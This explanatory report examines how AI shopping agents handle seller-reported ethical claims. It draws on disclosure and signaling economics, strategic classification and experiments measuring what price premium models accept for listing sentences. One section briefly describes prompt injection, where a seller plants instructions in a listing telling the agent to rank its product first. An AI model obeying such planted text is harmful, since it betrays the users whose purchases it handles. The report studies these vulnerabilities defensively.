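# Seller-Reported Product Claims and AI Agents That Buy on Values

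## How a seller's claim reaches an AI buying agent

A value-driven agent is an AI agent that chooses purchases based on its user's ethical or social values as well as price and quality. A person might tell it to prefer clothes from factories that pay decent wages, or a washing machine that a local shop can repair. People have long shopped this way. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) mentions fair-trade coffee and cruelty-free cosmetics. An agent can apply the same preferences to far more products than a person has time to compare, and the hope is that it will buy from sellers that have good practices and publish them.

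Most of what an agent can read about a factory or a supply chain comes from the seller, or from someone the seller pays. A seller-reported attribute is a product property for which they are the main source of information. Misreporting means claiming an attribute the product lacks, or overstating one it has.

### Agent shopping in late 2026

*A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) distinguishes agentic shopping, in which software helps find, compare and recommend products, from agentic commerce, in which it also handles checkout and payment. Agentic shopping is already common. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*).

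Letting AI software pay is much rarer than using it to shop. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but 23% trusted it with transactions. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same days in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much. Agent orders are growing fast from this small base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season, though it covers only merchants on Forter's network.

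The agents are also inconsistent shoppers. Wahba wrote that Visa had 22 of them shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, and that 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask. So for now, a person usually makes the final purchase. But a false claim can mislead the assistant earlier, when it chooses which products to show that person.

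### A simple scoring rule

A value-driven agent could rank products like this:

score = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + vₙrₙ − p

Here p is the price, rᵢ is the reported level of attribute i on a scale from 0 to 1, and vᵢ is the most the user would pay for that attribute in full. The sum includes ordinary qualities, such as warmth and fit, as well as ethical ones. The agent picks the product with the highest score.

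Commercial assistants do not publish a formula like this. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT may consider price, reviews, ease of use and the user's context, including saved memories and custom instructions, and it focuses more on price when the user names a budget. The formula is a simplification, but it shows where the seller's report enters the agent's decision.

For example, a jacket might cost 80 euros, and a user might value decent factory labor at 12 euros, meaning they would pay up to 12 euros more for this jacket than for an otherwise identical one from a factory with poor conditions. If the listing claims decent labor and the agent believes it, then r = 1, the claim adds 12 to the score, and the jacket competes as if it cost 68 euros. If an identical jacket without the claim sells for 75 euros, the scores are −68 and −75, leaving out the qualities the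 two share, and the agent buys the jacket with the claim.

The user comes out 7 euros ahead if the claim is true and pays 5 euros extra for nothing if it is false. The agent's arithmetic is the same in both cases because its rule uses the reported attribute r, while the user's benefit depends on the actual attribute a. The score therefore overstates the product's worth to the user by v(r − a), which is the full 12 euros for a jacket from a bad factory.

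### The path of a claim

The jacket's labor claim begins with wage and hour records kept by the factory's managers, who can falsify them. If anyone checks the records, it is usually a private auditor paid by the factory or the brand. A repairability claim begins with the manufacturer's engineers, who take the product apart and record the steps and tools it took.

The brand then turns the records into a phrase, such as "responsibly made". The phrase can leave out important limits, for example that the audit covered the sewing plant but not the mill that wove the cloth. Usually nobody outside the company has to approve the phrase before it is used, though a consumer authority or a competitor may object later.

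Next comes the product feed, a structured file in which a merchant describes its goods to a platform, one row for each item. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* sets the format for ChatGPT. The merchant fills in every field, down to the average star rating. Nine product fields are compulsory, among them title, description, brand and price. No field exists for wages, emissions or repairability, so the labor claim has to go into the free-text description, for which OpenAI recommends at most 5,000 characters. Other entries are easier to catch out:

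| Field | Example entry | What could expose a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| `price` | 80.00 EUR | The total at checkout |
| `gtin` (the barcode number) | 09506000134352 | Its last digit, which must fit the others arithmetically |
| `star_rating` | 4.50 | The reviews on the merchant's own page |
| `material` | Cotton | A laboratory test of the cloth |
| `description` | Sewn by fairly paid workers | Nothing in the feed, the parcel or the payment |

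OpenAI handles the accuracy of this information mainly by contract. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published in June, the merchant warrants that its information is "complete, correct and current" and covers OpenAI's losses if a third party sues over it. OpenAI can also ask a merchant to resolve discrepancies between the feed and the merchant's own website. That comparison can reveal an outdated price, but it only checks a labor claim against another statement by the same seller. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* documentation lists deceptive practices among the grounds for removing a product or banning a seller. It also states that recommended extras such as images, reviews and performance signals improve a merchant's ranking.

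The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for dealings between agents and shops, gives sellers the same freedom. In UCP's *Catalog Capability*, the business supplies the title, description and tags, and may add a `metadata` object with any custom data. A brand could put "fair wages: true" there. This looks more like a fact to software than marketing copy does, but the brand writes both, and the product tables have no field for marking a claim as verified. The protocol is stricter with buyers. A shopper's claim to a loyalty discount is provisional, and the business must enforce eligibility at checkout with binding transaction data. Prices also become authoritative only at checkout, but no later step confirms claims about the factory.

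Google has one field with looser controls than these and one with tighter controls. Google's *Question and answer [question_and_answer]* field, which feeds conversational search, accepts up to 30 question-and-answer pairs per product, and merchants can write both the questions and the answers. Google requires correct answers but describes no procedure for checking them. In Google's *Certification [certification]* field, the merchant names an authority, a certificate and often a code, and Google displays only combinations it supports. For energy labels, Google looks the product up in EPREL, the European Union's product database, and shows the class it finds there. An agent could also check a public register like this one for the attributes it covers.

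A marketplace or catalog service may then rewrite the text. Shopify, whose software runs online stores, gathers its merchants' products into one catalog that agents can search. The *Global Catalog MCP* reference puts the tag "Inferred" on fields that Shopify generates or enriches, including descriptions, materials and selling points. Shopify warns that the accuracy of these fields may vary and tells developers not to treat them as the merchant's own words. The catalog also groups offers from several merchants under one product. An agent that reads "ethically sewn" in one of these descriptions cannot tell from the text whether the phrase came from the brand, a reseller or Shopify's software.

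The assistant can then change the seller's wording further. ChatGPT may simplify titles and descriptions, and it generates short labels such as "Budget-friendly", which OpenAI says are not guarantees or verified statements. OpenAI does not verify reviews and ratings either. Rewriting can also remove the caution from a claim such as "we aim to work with audited suppliers". Sfiris warns that a model can turn an uncertain source into a confident sentence.

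An agent might compare the feed with the store's own pages, if it can open them. Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* describes Amazon's lawsuits and technical barriers against outside shopping agents. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 555 merchant sites with two kinds of software that identified themselves as automated. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites, and among retail sites the share was 29%. The pages that do open often leave out basic terms. Of the study's 330 online stores, only 18 published enough for an agent to work out the full price, including all charges. Since so few stores publish even that much, an agent can hardly count on their pages for information about wages.

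At purchase, the merchant's system returns a cart with items, taxes, shipping and totals, and a payment provider transfers the money. Newer payment protocols add cryptographic signatures, which are strong evidence of the amount and of the buyer's authorization. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that these signatures cover the transaction but not the decision that led to it. The order for the 80-euro jacket would record the price, but it doesn't have to include the labor claim that led the agent to choose the jacket.

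### Search, experience and credence attributes

Economists sort product qualities by when a buyer can verify them. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, such as a jacket's color, from experience qualities, which only use reveals, such as its warmth. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence qualities, which normal use never reveals. In their example, a patient whose appendix has been removed cannot tell whether the operation was necessary, because the patient feels the same afterward whether or not the organ was diseased.

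Factory wages are a credence attribute in the strictest sense. If workers on the same sewing line make one jacket in paid overtime and another in unpaid overtime, examining the cloth or stitching won't show which is which. The evidence is in payroll records and in what the workers say when they can speak freely.

Owners can check only some environmental claims. A household can measure a refrigerator's electricity use with a cheap plug-in meter, but it can't measure the emissions from making the steel. Repairability claims are also only partly checkable. An owner can take a phone apart to see whether the battery is glued in, but can't yet check a promise that spare parts will still be on sale at a reasonable price in seven years.

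The boundaries depend on cost. Darby and Karni argued that judging a credence quality takes additional, expensive information, and a buyer of one jacket will not pay for a trip to the factory. An agent with millions of users could in principle spread that expense across them. But it cannot rely on earlier buyers' pooled reviews, the usual remedy for experience attributes. Customers who wore the jacket through a winter know whether it is warm, but all they know about the factory's wages is what they read in the listing.

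### False data and hidden instructions

Security research on shopping agents has concentrated on a different problem, prompt injection, in which a seller plants instructions to the model in a listing, such as an order to rank this jacket first and disregard the others. The attack can work because a language model takes in its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Defenses look for passages written to steer the model or restrict what the agent can do after it reads outside material.

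A false labor claim such as "Our sewers earn a living wage" is ordinary data in the right field and format, and it contains no instructions to the agent. An honest brand would use the same words, so a filter that examines only the text can't tell the two listings apart. Removing every hidden instruction from a catalog would therefore leave the false claims in place.

Signatures and integrity checks do not close this gap either. Sfiris notes that a protocol message can be valid in form while its commercial premise is false. The architecture in that paper compares a decision with the merchant's current records just before the agent acts on it. In seven test scenarios, a detail such as the price, the stock or the evidence behind a generated claim changed after the agent had received permission. Each time, the system blocked the action until it had a fresh decision. But the design assumes that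 the merchant's own data stores are sound. A labor claim that was false when someone entered it would match those records at every later check. The system would then have good provenance for the claim, meaning a reliable record of who made it and how it reached the agent, even though the claim was false.

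## Why rewarding claims leads sellers to misreport

The Substack essay *Agentic Shopping Makes Conscious Consumerism Actually Work* makes a hopeful case that agents that buy on values would lead companies to disclose more. Few shoppers today have time to read about a company's suppliers, so a company that publishes the details gains little and exposes its flaws, while rivals that publish nothing look normal. Because an agent can read everything, companies with good practices would publish more, agents would send them customers, and other companies would follow. Eventually silence would become a bad sign, because a company with something good to report would have reported it.

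Wikström, Heikensten and Janson share this hope in *Easy does it*, published on the website of the company Doconomy. They expect agents that understand the environmental and social impact of every transaction to make the better option the default.

### Why silence can give a seller away

Grossman (1981) worked out the last step of this argument, which economists call unraveling, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. He imagined a seller of closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many are in each box. If a label reads "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because with seven the seller would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number that fits the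 label, the seller does best to print the true number.

Suppose the labor conditions at four jacket factories are worth 0, 4, 8 and 12 euros to a user. If all four stay silent, an agent can only credit each with the average, 6 euros. The best factory then gains by disclosing, because it is credited with 12 euros instead of 6. The average of the other three is 4, so the factory worth 8 discloses next. That leaves an average of 2, so the factory worth 4 discloses too. Only the worst factory stays silent, and the agent can infer from its silence that its conditions are worth 0.

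Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds many pieces of data about a product. He also found that when a buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports only the most favorable ones. Human shoppers are in roughly that buyer's position. An agent can take in far more facts, so on this point the theory supports the hopeful argument.

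However, both proofs assume that sellers can't lie. Milgrom's salesman may conceal data but "cannot misreport" it. Milgrom thought this assumption might hold if a demonstration could verify the facts or if the law required truth in advertising. Grossman considered only statements that a third party can check after the sale at negligible cost, such as the weight of a diamond. A seller can guarantee such statements. He gave a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world as an example of a statement too vague to verify.

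Grossman relied on warranties against a visible event for qualities that are too expensive to verify. Badly built cars break down more often, so a seller who knows a car is bad will hesitate to insure the buyer against breakdowns. Factory wages are a credence attribute, so there is no such event to insure against.

If sellers can lie and buyers can never open the box, a seller with no apples can print "100 apples" as easily as a seller with a full box. Every box ends up with the same label, so buyers learn nothing from it. Likewise, once the best of the four factories publishes its working conditions, the other three can copy its description. According to the essay itself, little stops a competitor from claiming the same thing without doing the work. The essay expresses the hope that auditable video footage and other data will eventually back up what companies report. That could restore the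 assumption behind unraveling, but the text that merchants send to AI platforms today comes with no such evidence.

### When a claim carries information

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and communication is more informative when the two parties' interests are closer.

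*Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) covers the extreme case, in which the sender wants a yes whatever the truth is. The sender's messages then carry no information in any equilibrium, meaning any situation in which neither side gains by changing its own behavior. The seller of a single jacket is close to this case because it wants the sale whether or not the workers who made the jacket earned a decent wage.

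A seller with two products can sometimes gain by reporting honestly. In an example from the same lecture, a seller earns the same from either of two goods, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a brand that earned the same profit on jackets from two factories could honestly tell an agent which factory treats its workers better. But decent wages cost money, so the brand would often earn more by steering the agent to the jacket from the worse factory.

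A message can also be credible because it is expensive to send. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that education can separate able workers from less able ones even if it teaches them nothing. In its example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and the others 1, and a unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and the others 1. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Those 1.5 units cost an able worker 0.75, which is less than the extra 1 in wages, so able workers get the education. The same units cost the others 1.5, so they don't.

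A signal of quality works when better sellers can send it more easily than worse ones. Any factory can write "Sewn by fairly paid workers" with almost no effort, so the sentence alone can't separate good factories from bad ones. It could if liars faced a large enough penalty, because a bad factory would then risk more than a good one by making the claim.

For most real claims, a seller can lie, but lying has some drawback. Kartik (2008) modeled this situation in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. The drawback might be the risk of a random audit, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. Almost every sender in the model exaggerates. The receiver expects this and adjusts for it, so the exaggeration doesn't fool the receiver on average, but a sender who reports the truth looks worse than it is. At the top of the scale, senders of different quality use the same highest messages,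 so the receiver can't tell them apart.

The receiver in Kartik's model understands the sender's motives. An agent that takes listings at face value doesn't correct for exaggeration, so exaggeration can mislead it every time.

### Comply, lie or stay silent

A seller of the jacket from the earlier example has three options. It can comply (provide decent labor conditions and advertise them), advertise such conditions falsely, or make no claim.

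Suppose the agent believes the claim, and the seller can raise its price by the full 12 euros that the user would pay for decent labor. Complying adds 6 euros to the cost of a jacket. Lying costs 0.50 euros, for instance to prepare false records. With probability p the lie comes to light, and the seller then loses F, which includes any refund, fine and lost business. These amounts are illustrative, and all of them are per jacket. The seller's gain is:

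- comply: 12 − 6 = 6 euros
- lie: 12 − 0.50 − pF = 11.50 − pF euros
- stay silent: 0 euros

Lying is more profitable than complying as long as the expected penalty, pF, is below 5.50 euros, and more profitable than staying silent as long as pF is below 11.50 euros. If F is 100 euros, the detection rates needed to remove these advantages are 5.5% and 11.5%, respectively.

The detection rate needed to stop a seller from lying depends on what it would do instead. A factory that can comply for 6 euros would comply, so a rate of 5.5% is enough. A factory that would have to spend 15 euros would lose money by complying, so its honest alternative is to make no claim. That factory keeps lying until the detection rate reaches 11.5%.

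| Detection rate, with F at 100 euros | Gain from lying | Best choice if complying costs 6 euros | Best choice if complying costs 15 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.50 euros | Lie | Lie |
| 5% | 6.50 euros | Lie | Lie |
| 8% | 3.50 euros | Comply | Lie |
| 12% | −0.50 euros | Comply | Stay silent |

A loss of 100 euros is a heavy penalty on a jacket that sells for about 80. If a seller caught lying only had to return the 12-euro premium, the chance of being caught would have to be 46% to make complying better than lying, and 96% to make silence better.

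A bigger reward doesn't solve the problem. If the user valued decent labor at 20 euros instead of 12, complying and lying would each earn 8 euros more, and the gap between them would stay the same. The larger reward would make compliance affordable for more factories, but also make lying more attractive to those that now stay silent.

A small reward can be worse than none. With a detection rate of 2% and F at 100 euros, a false claim costs the seller 2.50 euros in total, and a true one costs 6. If the agent adds 4 euros to the score for a labor claim, a seller would lose 2 euros by complying but gain 1.50 by lying, so only sellers who lie respond to the reward.

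Treating silence as a bad sign also makes lying more attractive. An agent that draws no conclusion from silence might assume an unlabeled jacket was made in average conditions and value those at perhaps 3 euros, so a claim adds only 9. If the agent assumes the worst instead, the claim adds the full 12. Unraveling depends on this incentive to make claims, but a factory with nothing good to report has the same incentive.

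The calculation leaves out conscience. Some owners would pay decent wages without any reward, and Kartik cites experiments suggesting that people dislike lying even when it has no material consequences for them. So an expected penalty below 5.50 euros won't make every seller lie, but those who stay honest give up money by doing so.

With these numbers, lying is also most tempting for the worst factories, since compliance would cost them the most. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) describes a different pattern in a model where manipulation takes little effort but may fail. People just short of the threshold take the risk because they need only a small manipulation, which will probably work. A factory with a few missing overtime payments might be in this position. If real improvement takes enough effort in the model, everyone who can benefit from manipulation chooses to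 manipulate.

### Gaming and real improvement

Computer scientists study the same incentives under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can change, at a cost, the traits it uses. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, and starts admitting students on that basis. Parents respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads. The Contestant makes such a change whenever it costs less than acceptance is worth.

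Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" for tactics like the attic of books, which aren't dishonest or against the rules. A false wage claim is dishonest, but the seller weighs its cost against the reward in the same way.

A Jury that knows the costs can allow for gaming by raising its requirement. If a book costs 10 euros and admission is worth 500 euros, a family will buy up to 50 extra books, so a school that wants homes with 100 books could ask for 150. This works because each extra book costs money. An agent can't protect itself by demanding a stronger labor claim, because a seller can write "twice the living wage" as easily as "a living wage".

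Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It classified them more accurately than a standard method, even with little gaming and only rough estimates of how hard gaming would be. But changing a spam message can defeat its purpose, as when a spammer removes a link to malware, whereas a seller can add a false labor claim and still sell the same jacket.

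Some responses to a rule are what its designer wants. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a scoring rule can reward real improvement without rewarding gaming even more. In their example, a student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. Cheating is the fastest way to raise the test score. But matching the gains from an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying, so a teacher who weights the two grades well can get the student to study.

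If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could replace an hour of studying with a total of 48 minutes of cheating and copying. No grading scheme based on those two scores could then get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any rule that rewards higher scores can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum of the scores can too.

The jacket's scoring rule is already a weighted sum, and making it more elaborate wouldn't help while a 0.50-euro lie can replace 6 euros of real improvement. Evidence such as payroll records or workers' own accounts could help, because decent wages would improve it and a seller would have to fake each piece separately. For this to work, faking all of it would have to cost at least 6 euros a jacket. Extra fields in the product feed add little to that cost, because the seller can paste the same false sentence into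 each one.

Neither of these models includes inspections or fines. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) added both in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* and found that a rule-maker deters faking when the detection rate times the penalty is at least what they call the rent. The rent is the cost of honest improvement or the value of the reward, whichever is lower, minus the cost of faking. For the jacket factory that can comply for 6 euros, the rent is 6 − 0.50 = 5.50 euros. For the factory that would have to spend 15 euros to comply, it is 12 − 0.50 = 11.50 euros. Their penalty includes the lost reward, just as F includes any refund.

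In their example, acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant. Earning a credential lowers the applicant's payoff by 0.6, while inflating a figure for personal assets lowers it by 0.2. An applicant caught faking ends up 2 worse off than an accepted one. At a detection rate of 5%, faking lowers the payoff by 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, faking lowers it by 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

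When several attributes count toward a score, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's applicant fakes the one with the lowest total cost, including the expected penalty. Similarly, if an agent rewards labor conditions, emissions and repairability together, a seller would tend to lie about whichever is hardest to check, after allowing for how much the claim adds to the score.

### How honest sellers lose out

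So far the seller has kept the whole 12-euro premium, but competition usually forces prices down, which hurts honest sellers more than dishonest ones. Suppose a jacket costs 70 euros to make and sell without decent labor conditions. It then costs the honest seller 76 euros and the liar 70.50.

If the honest seller asks 80 euros and the liar asks 75, an agent that accepts both claims scores the honest seller −68 and the liar −63, so it buys from the liar. The honest seller can't match the price without losing a euro on every jacket. At 75 euros, the liar makes 4.50 euros per jacket, or 2.50 after an expected penalty of 2 euros.

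Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. In his model, used cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average car on offer is worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

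Akerlof applied this reasoning to fraud, writing that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". The loss therefore includes both the money buyers lose to cheats and the legitimate trade that disappears.

The jacket market could collapse in a similar way if agents learned how many labor claims were true. If 60% were true, a claim would be worth 7.20 euros on average, and a seller who spent 6 euros to comply would gain 1.20 euros. If only 40% were true, a claim would be worth 4.80 euros, and the same seller would lose 1.20 euros. Some honest sellers would then stop complying, the share of true claims would fall further, and the claim would lose the rest of its value.

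Used-car buyers can learn to expect bad cars because they eventually find out what they bought, but people who choose a jacket for the conditions in its factory may never learn whether the seller's claim was true. Buyers could therefore keep paying the premium long after most of the claims had become false, and the money would go mainly to sellers who lied.

### What changes when agents do the buying

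Sellers made false claims long before AI agents existed, but human shoppers respond to such claims in different ways. One notices a claim about wages, another doubts it, and a third cares only about the product's color. Agents could respond much more uniformly, because many users may rely on the same assistant. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* predicts that agents will increasingly govern how markets work and what shoppers choose, while consumer law still assumes that a person is deliberating.

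Shopify tells store owners that their products are automatically discoverable through ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Mode, and offers advice on optimizing a store for AI shoppers. A merchant who learns which wording these assistants favor can use it to influence what they recommend to everyone who asks for a jacket.

A seller can easily find that wording by publishing several versions of a listing, asking an assistant for a warm jacket from a decent factory, and seeing which version it recommends. Testing the wording on human customers would require a market survey and take much longer. Keeping the scoring rule secret offers limited protection, since Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders who know how the system works.

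Small differences can also matter more, because under the simple scoring rule a jacket that leads by one cent wins the sale. If 10,000 users with the same preferences used the same agent, they would all get that jacket. Real assistants are less consistent, as Visa's trial with 22 of them showed, and users' preferences differ. Experiments have measured how much changes to a listing affect agents' choices.

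Extra sales also make lying cheaper per jacket. Decent wages add 6 euros to the cost of every jacket, but a seller may need to falsify the records only once. If that costs 5,000 euros and the seller sells 10,000 jackets, the cost per jacket is the 0.50 euros in the example. A fixed fine of 1 million euros would add 100 euros per jacket. If agents raised sales to 100,000 jackets, the false records would cost 0.05 euros per jacket and the fine 10 euros. Lies would then have to be caught almost 60% of the time to make complying the better choice, and no detection rate could make silence better than lying. A fine that rose with sales would avoid this, and a larger seller might attract more scrutiny.

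Agents also have some advantages over human shoppers, such as being able to compare a seller's claim with other sources before every purchase. Consumer Reports' *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* presents two of the organization's prototypes and its vision of how shopping agents could provide trusted information. Product testers can find a poor zipper, but they would need evidence from the factory to judge a claim about wages.

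Theory gives some support to comparing sources. Wolitzky describes a receiver who hears from two informed senders and takes an action that both dislike whenever their reports differ. If each expects the other to tell the truth, neither gains by lying. An agent could ask both the brand and the factory about wages and refuse to buy if they disagreed. But the two could agree on the same lie, since both profit from the sale. The workers or their union would be a better second source, because they have less reason to protect a false claim.

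Agents can also remember sellers' past behavior. Spence noted that people who expect to be in a market repeatedly may invest in a reputation for accurate reports. Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989) describes a 1981 model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which prices stay above cost, so sellers keep quality high to protect their future profits.

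For the jacket seller, those future profits are part of F. If a brand earns 6 euros on each honestly labeled jacket and would lose the next 17 such sales for every false claim discovered, each discovery would lose it 102 euros. An assistant with millions of users could impose this loss quickly, because a single discovery could change its recommendations to all of them. A seller who can reopen under a new name has much less to lose, and the threat of lost sales only deters false claims if someone discovers them.

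## How AI buying agents respond to claims in experiments

The jacket example assumes that the agent values a labor claim at 12 euros. Researchers study how much real AI models value claims by looking at the choices the models make. In most of these experiments, a model sees two or more listings, one with an extra sentence or badge, and the researchers count how often the model picks that listing.

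### Putting a price on a claim

Counting how often a model chooses a product can fail to distinguish weak claims from strong ones. When two products are otherwise identical, even a slight preference can decide every trial, so either kind of claim may win 100% of the time. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) instead raised the price of the product with the claim until the model chose it only half the time. They call that price increase the claim's price-equivalent.

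Let S(g) be the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the claim when it costs g percent more than the other. The claim's price-equivalent is the smallest g at which S(g) is 50% or less. If a model chose the product in 60% of trials at a 12% premium and in 30% at an 18% premium, a straight line between those points would cross 50% at 14%.

The simple scoring rule also implies a price-equivalent. An agent that values decent labor at 12 euros is indifferent between a plain jacket at 75 euros and the same jacket with a decent-labor claim at 87 euros. The claim's price-equivalent is therefore 12/75, or 16% of the plain jacket's price.

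Each trial showed a model two product cards with the same star rating, number of ratings and specifications. The researchers added a sentence to one card, told the model that a customer wanted to buy headphones or a coffee machine, and asked which it would recommend. They used six pairs of products in each category and eight price premiums from 0 to 26%, and ran every combination 24 times, so pricing one claim in one category on one model took 1,152 trials. The audit covered seven models and 113,472 trials.

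Models also tend to pick the first option listed. To keep this from biasing the estimates, the researchers put the product with the claim first in exactly half of the trials and attached the claim to each product in a pair equally often.

Experiments tested the full set of claims on OpenAI's GPT-4o. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials, but it also chose headphones with a neutral factual sentence almost every time. The two sentences differed in effect only when the price rose. The neutral sentence lost its advantage at a premium of about 2%, while the best-seller claim kept its advantage up to a premium of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair.

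Six of the additions won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Ranking claims by choice counts can also reverse their order by price-equivalent. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of choices but had a price-equivalent of only 1.6%, while "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", shown against the equivalent "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other card, won only 72% but had a price-equivalent of 22.3%.

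Among nearly identical jackets at 75 euros, even a claim that the agent values at just 1% of the price could win one brand most of the sales. But the claim would not bring in enough to pay for better wages, because the agent would choose another jacket if the seller raised the price by more than 75 cents.

### Which claims earned a premium

The table gives the price-equivalents that Buecheler and colleagues measured for GPT-4o.

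| Sentence added to the listing | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| A recommendation by experts on that kind of product | 19.8% | 21.6% |
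| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| A neutral sentence | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Bolder popularity claims earned much more than modest ones. The bolder claims combined larger numbers with phrases such as "best-selling", so the experiment does not separate their effects. If labor claims work the same way, a dishonest seller would earn more by claiming "twice the living wage" than by claiming "decent pay".

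GPT-4o responded to what the sentences meant. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth a 19.8% premium on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine. A neutral sentence of the same length did not cancel the popularity claim's advantage, so the premium did not come from the extra words alone. But the model saw only the two cards, so it could not check whether a relevant claim was true.

The researchers stipulated that every added sentence was true of its product. A high price-equivalent therefore does not prove that the model made a mistake, since a sensible shopper might also pay extra for headphones that experts recommend. The figure measures the premium a model will accept on the seller's word alone, so a seller who put the same sentence on the same card would collect the same premium even if the claim were false.

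The effects of claims may also add up. When the researchers combined a popularity claim, an expert recommendation and a scarcity claim in listings shown to GPT-4o, they found no sign that the claims weakened or strengthened each other, though with only six product pairs they could have missed a moderate effect. The simple scoring rule also adds its attributes together. If ethical claims add up too, a seller could earn three premiums on a jacket by mentioning decent wages, low emissions and easy repair in the listing, and a dishonest seller could easily make all three claims.

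A seller could use price-equivalents to choose its wording. Buecheler and colleagues tried this with nine claims for headphones, picking the one with the highest price-equivalent and measuring it again in new trials. It was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine. Rewording had a smaller effect. Twelve truthful rewrites of one product's description, all containing the same claims, had price-equivalents between 2.3% and 8.0%.

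### Why the premium depends on the model

The same expert recommendation was worth a price premium of 19.8% to GPT-4o, 14.0% to Llama-3.3-70B, 4.0% to Claude Haiku and 1.6% to Claude Sonnet. At equal prices, every model in the comparison, including Claude Sonnet, chose the recommended product at least 75% of the time, but Claude Sonnet switched to the cheaper product at a smaller price difference than the others.

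A claim's price-equivalent depends on both the claim's pull and the model's sensitivity to price. Suppose a model's choice depends on c − sg, where c is the claim's pull, g is the percentage premium and s is the weight the model gives to each percent of price. The model favors neither product when g = c/s, so a small price-equivalent can come from a weak pull or from a strong aversion to paying more.

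Amazon's Nova Micro, by contrast, chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price difference was 10%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did so 1% of the time. Nova Micro also kept choosing the product with the strong best-seller claim at more than double the price, but this apparent trust in the claim mostly reflects how little price affects its choices.

These differences affect whether lying pays. If a labor claim were worth as much as the expert recommendation, it would earn the seller of a 75-euro jacket up to 14.85 euros from GPT-4o and 1.20 euros from Claude Sonnet. With the earlier figures of a 2% chance of detection and a loss of 100 euros, a false claim costs 2.50 euros and a true one 6 euros.

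| Premium the agent accepts | Gain from complying | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| 14.85 euros | 8.85 euros | 12.35 euros |
| 1.20 euros | −4.80 euros | −1.30 euros |

When an agent watches the price closely, neither dishonest sellers nor honest factories gain anything from their claims. The agent protects its user's money by mostly giving up on the user's values.

The format of the listing can also matter. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When they gave Jev the product cards as structured data, the value of the best-seller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%. This is a single result on an unusual model, but it is a reason to be wary of structured fields that sellers fill in themselves, such as UCP's `metadata`.

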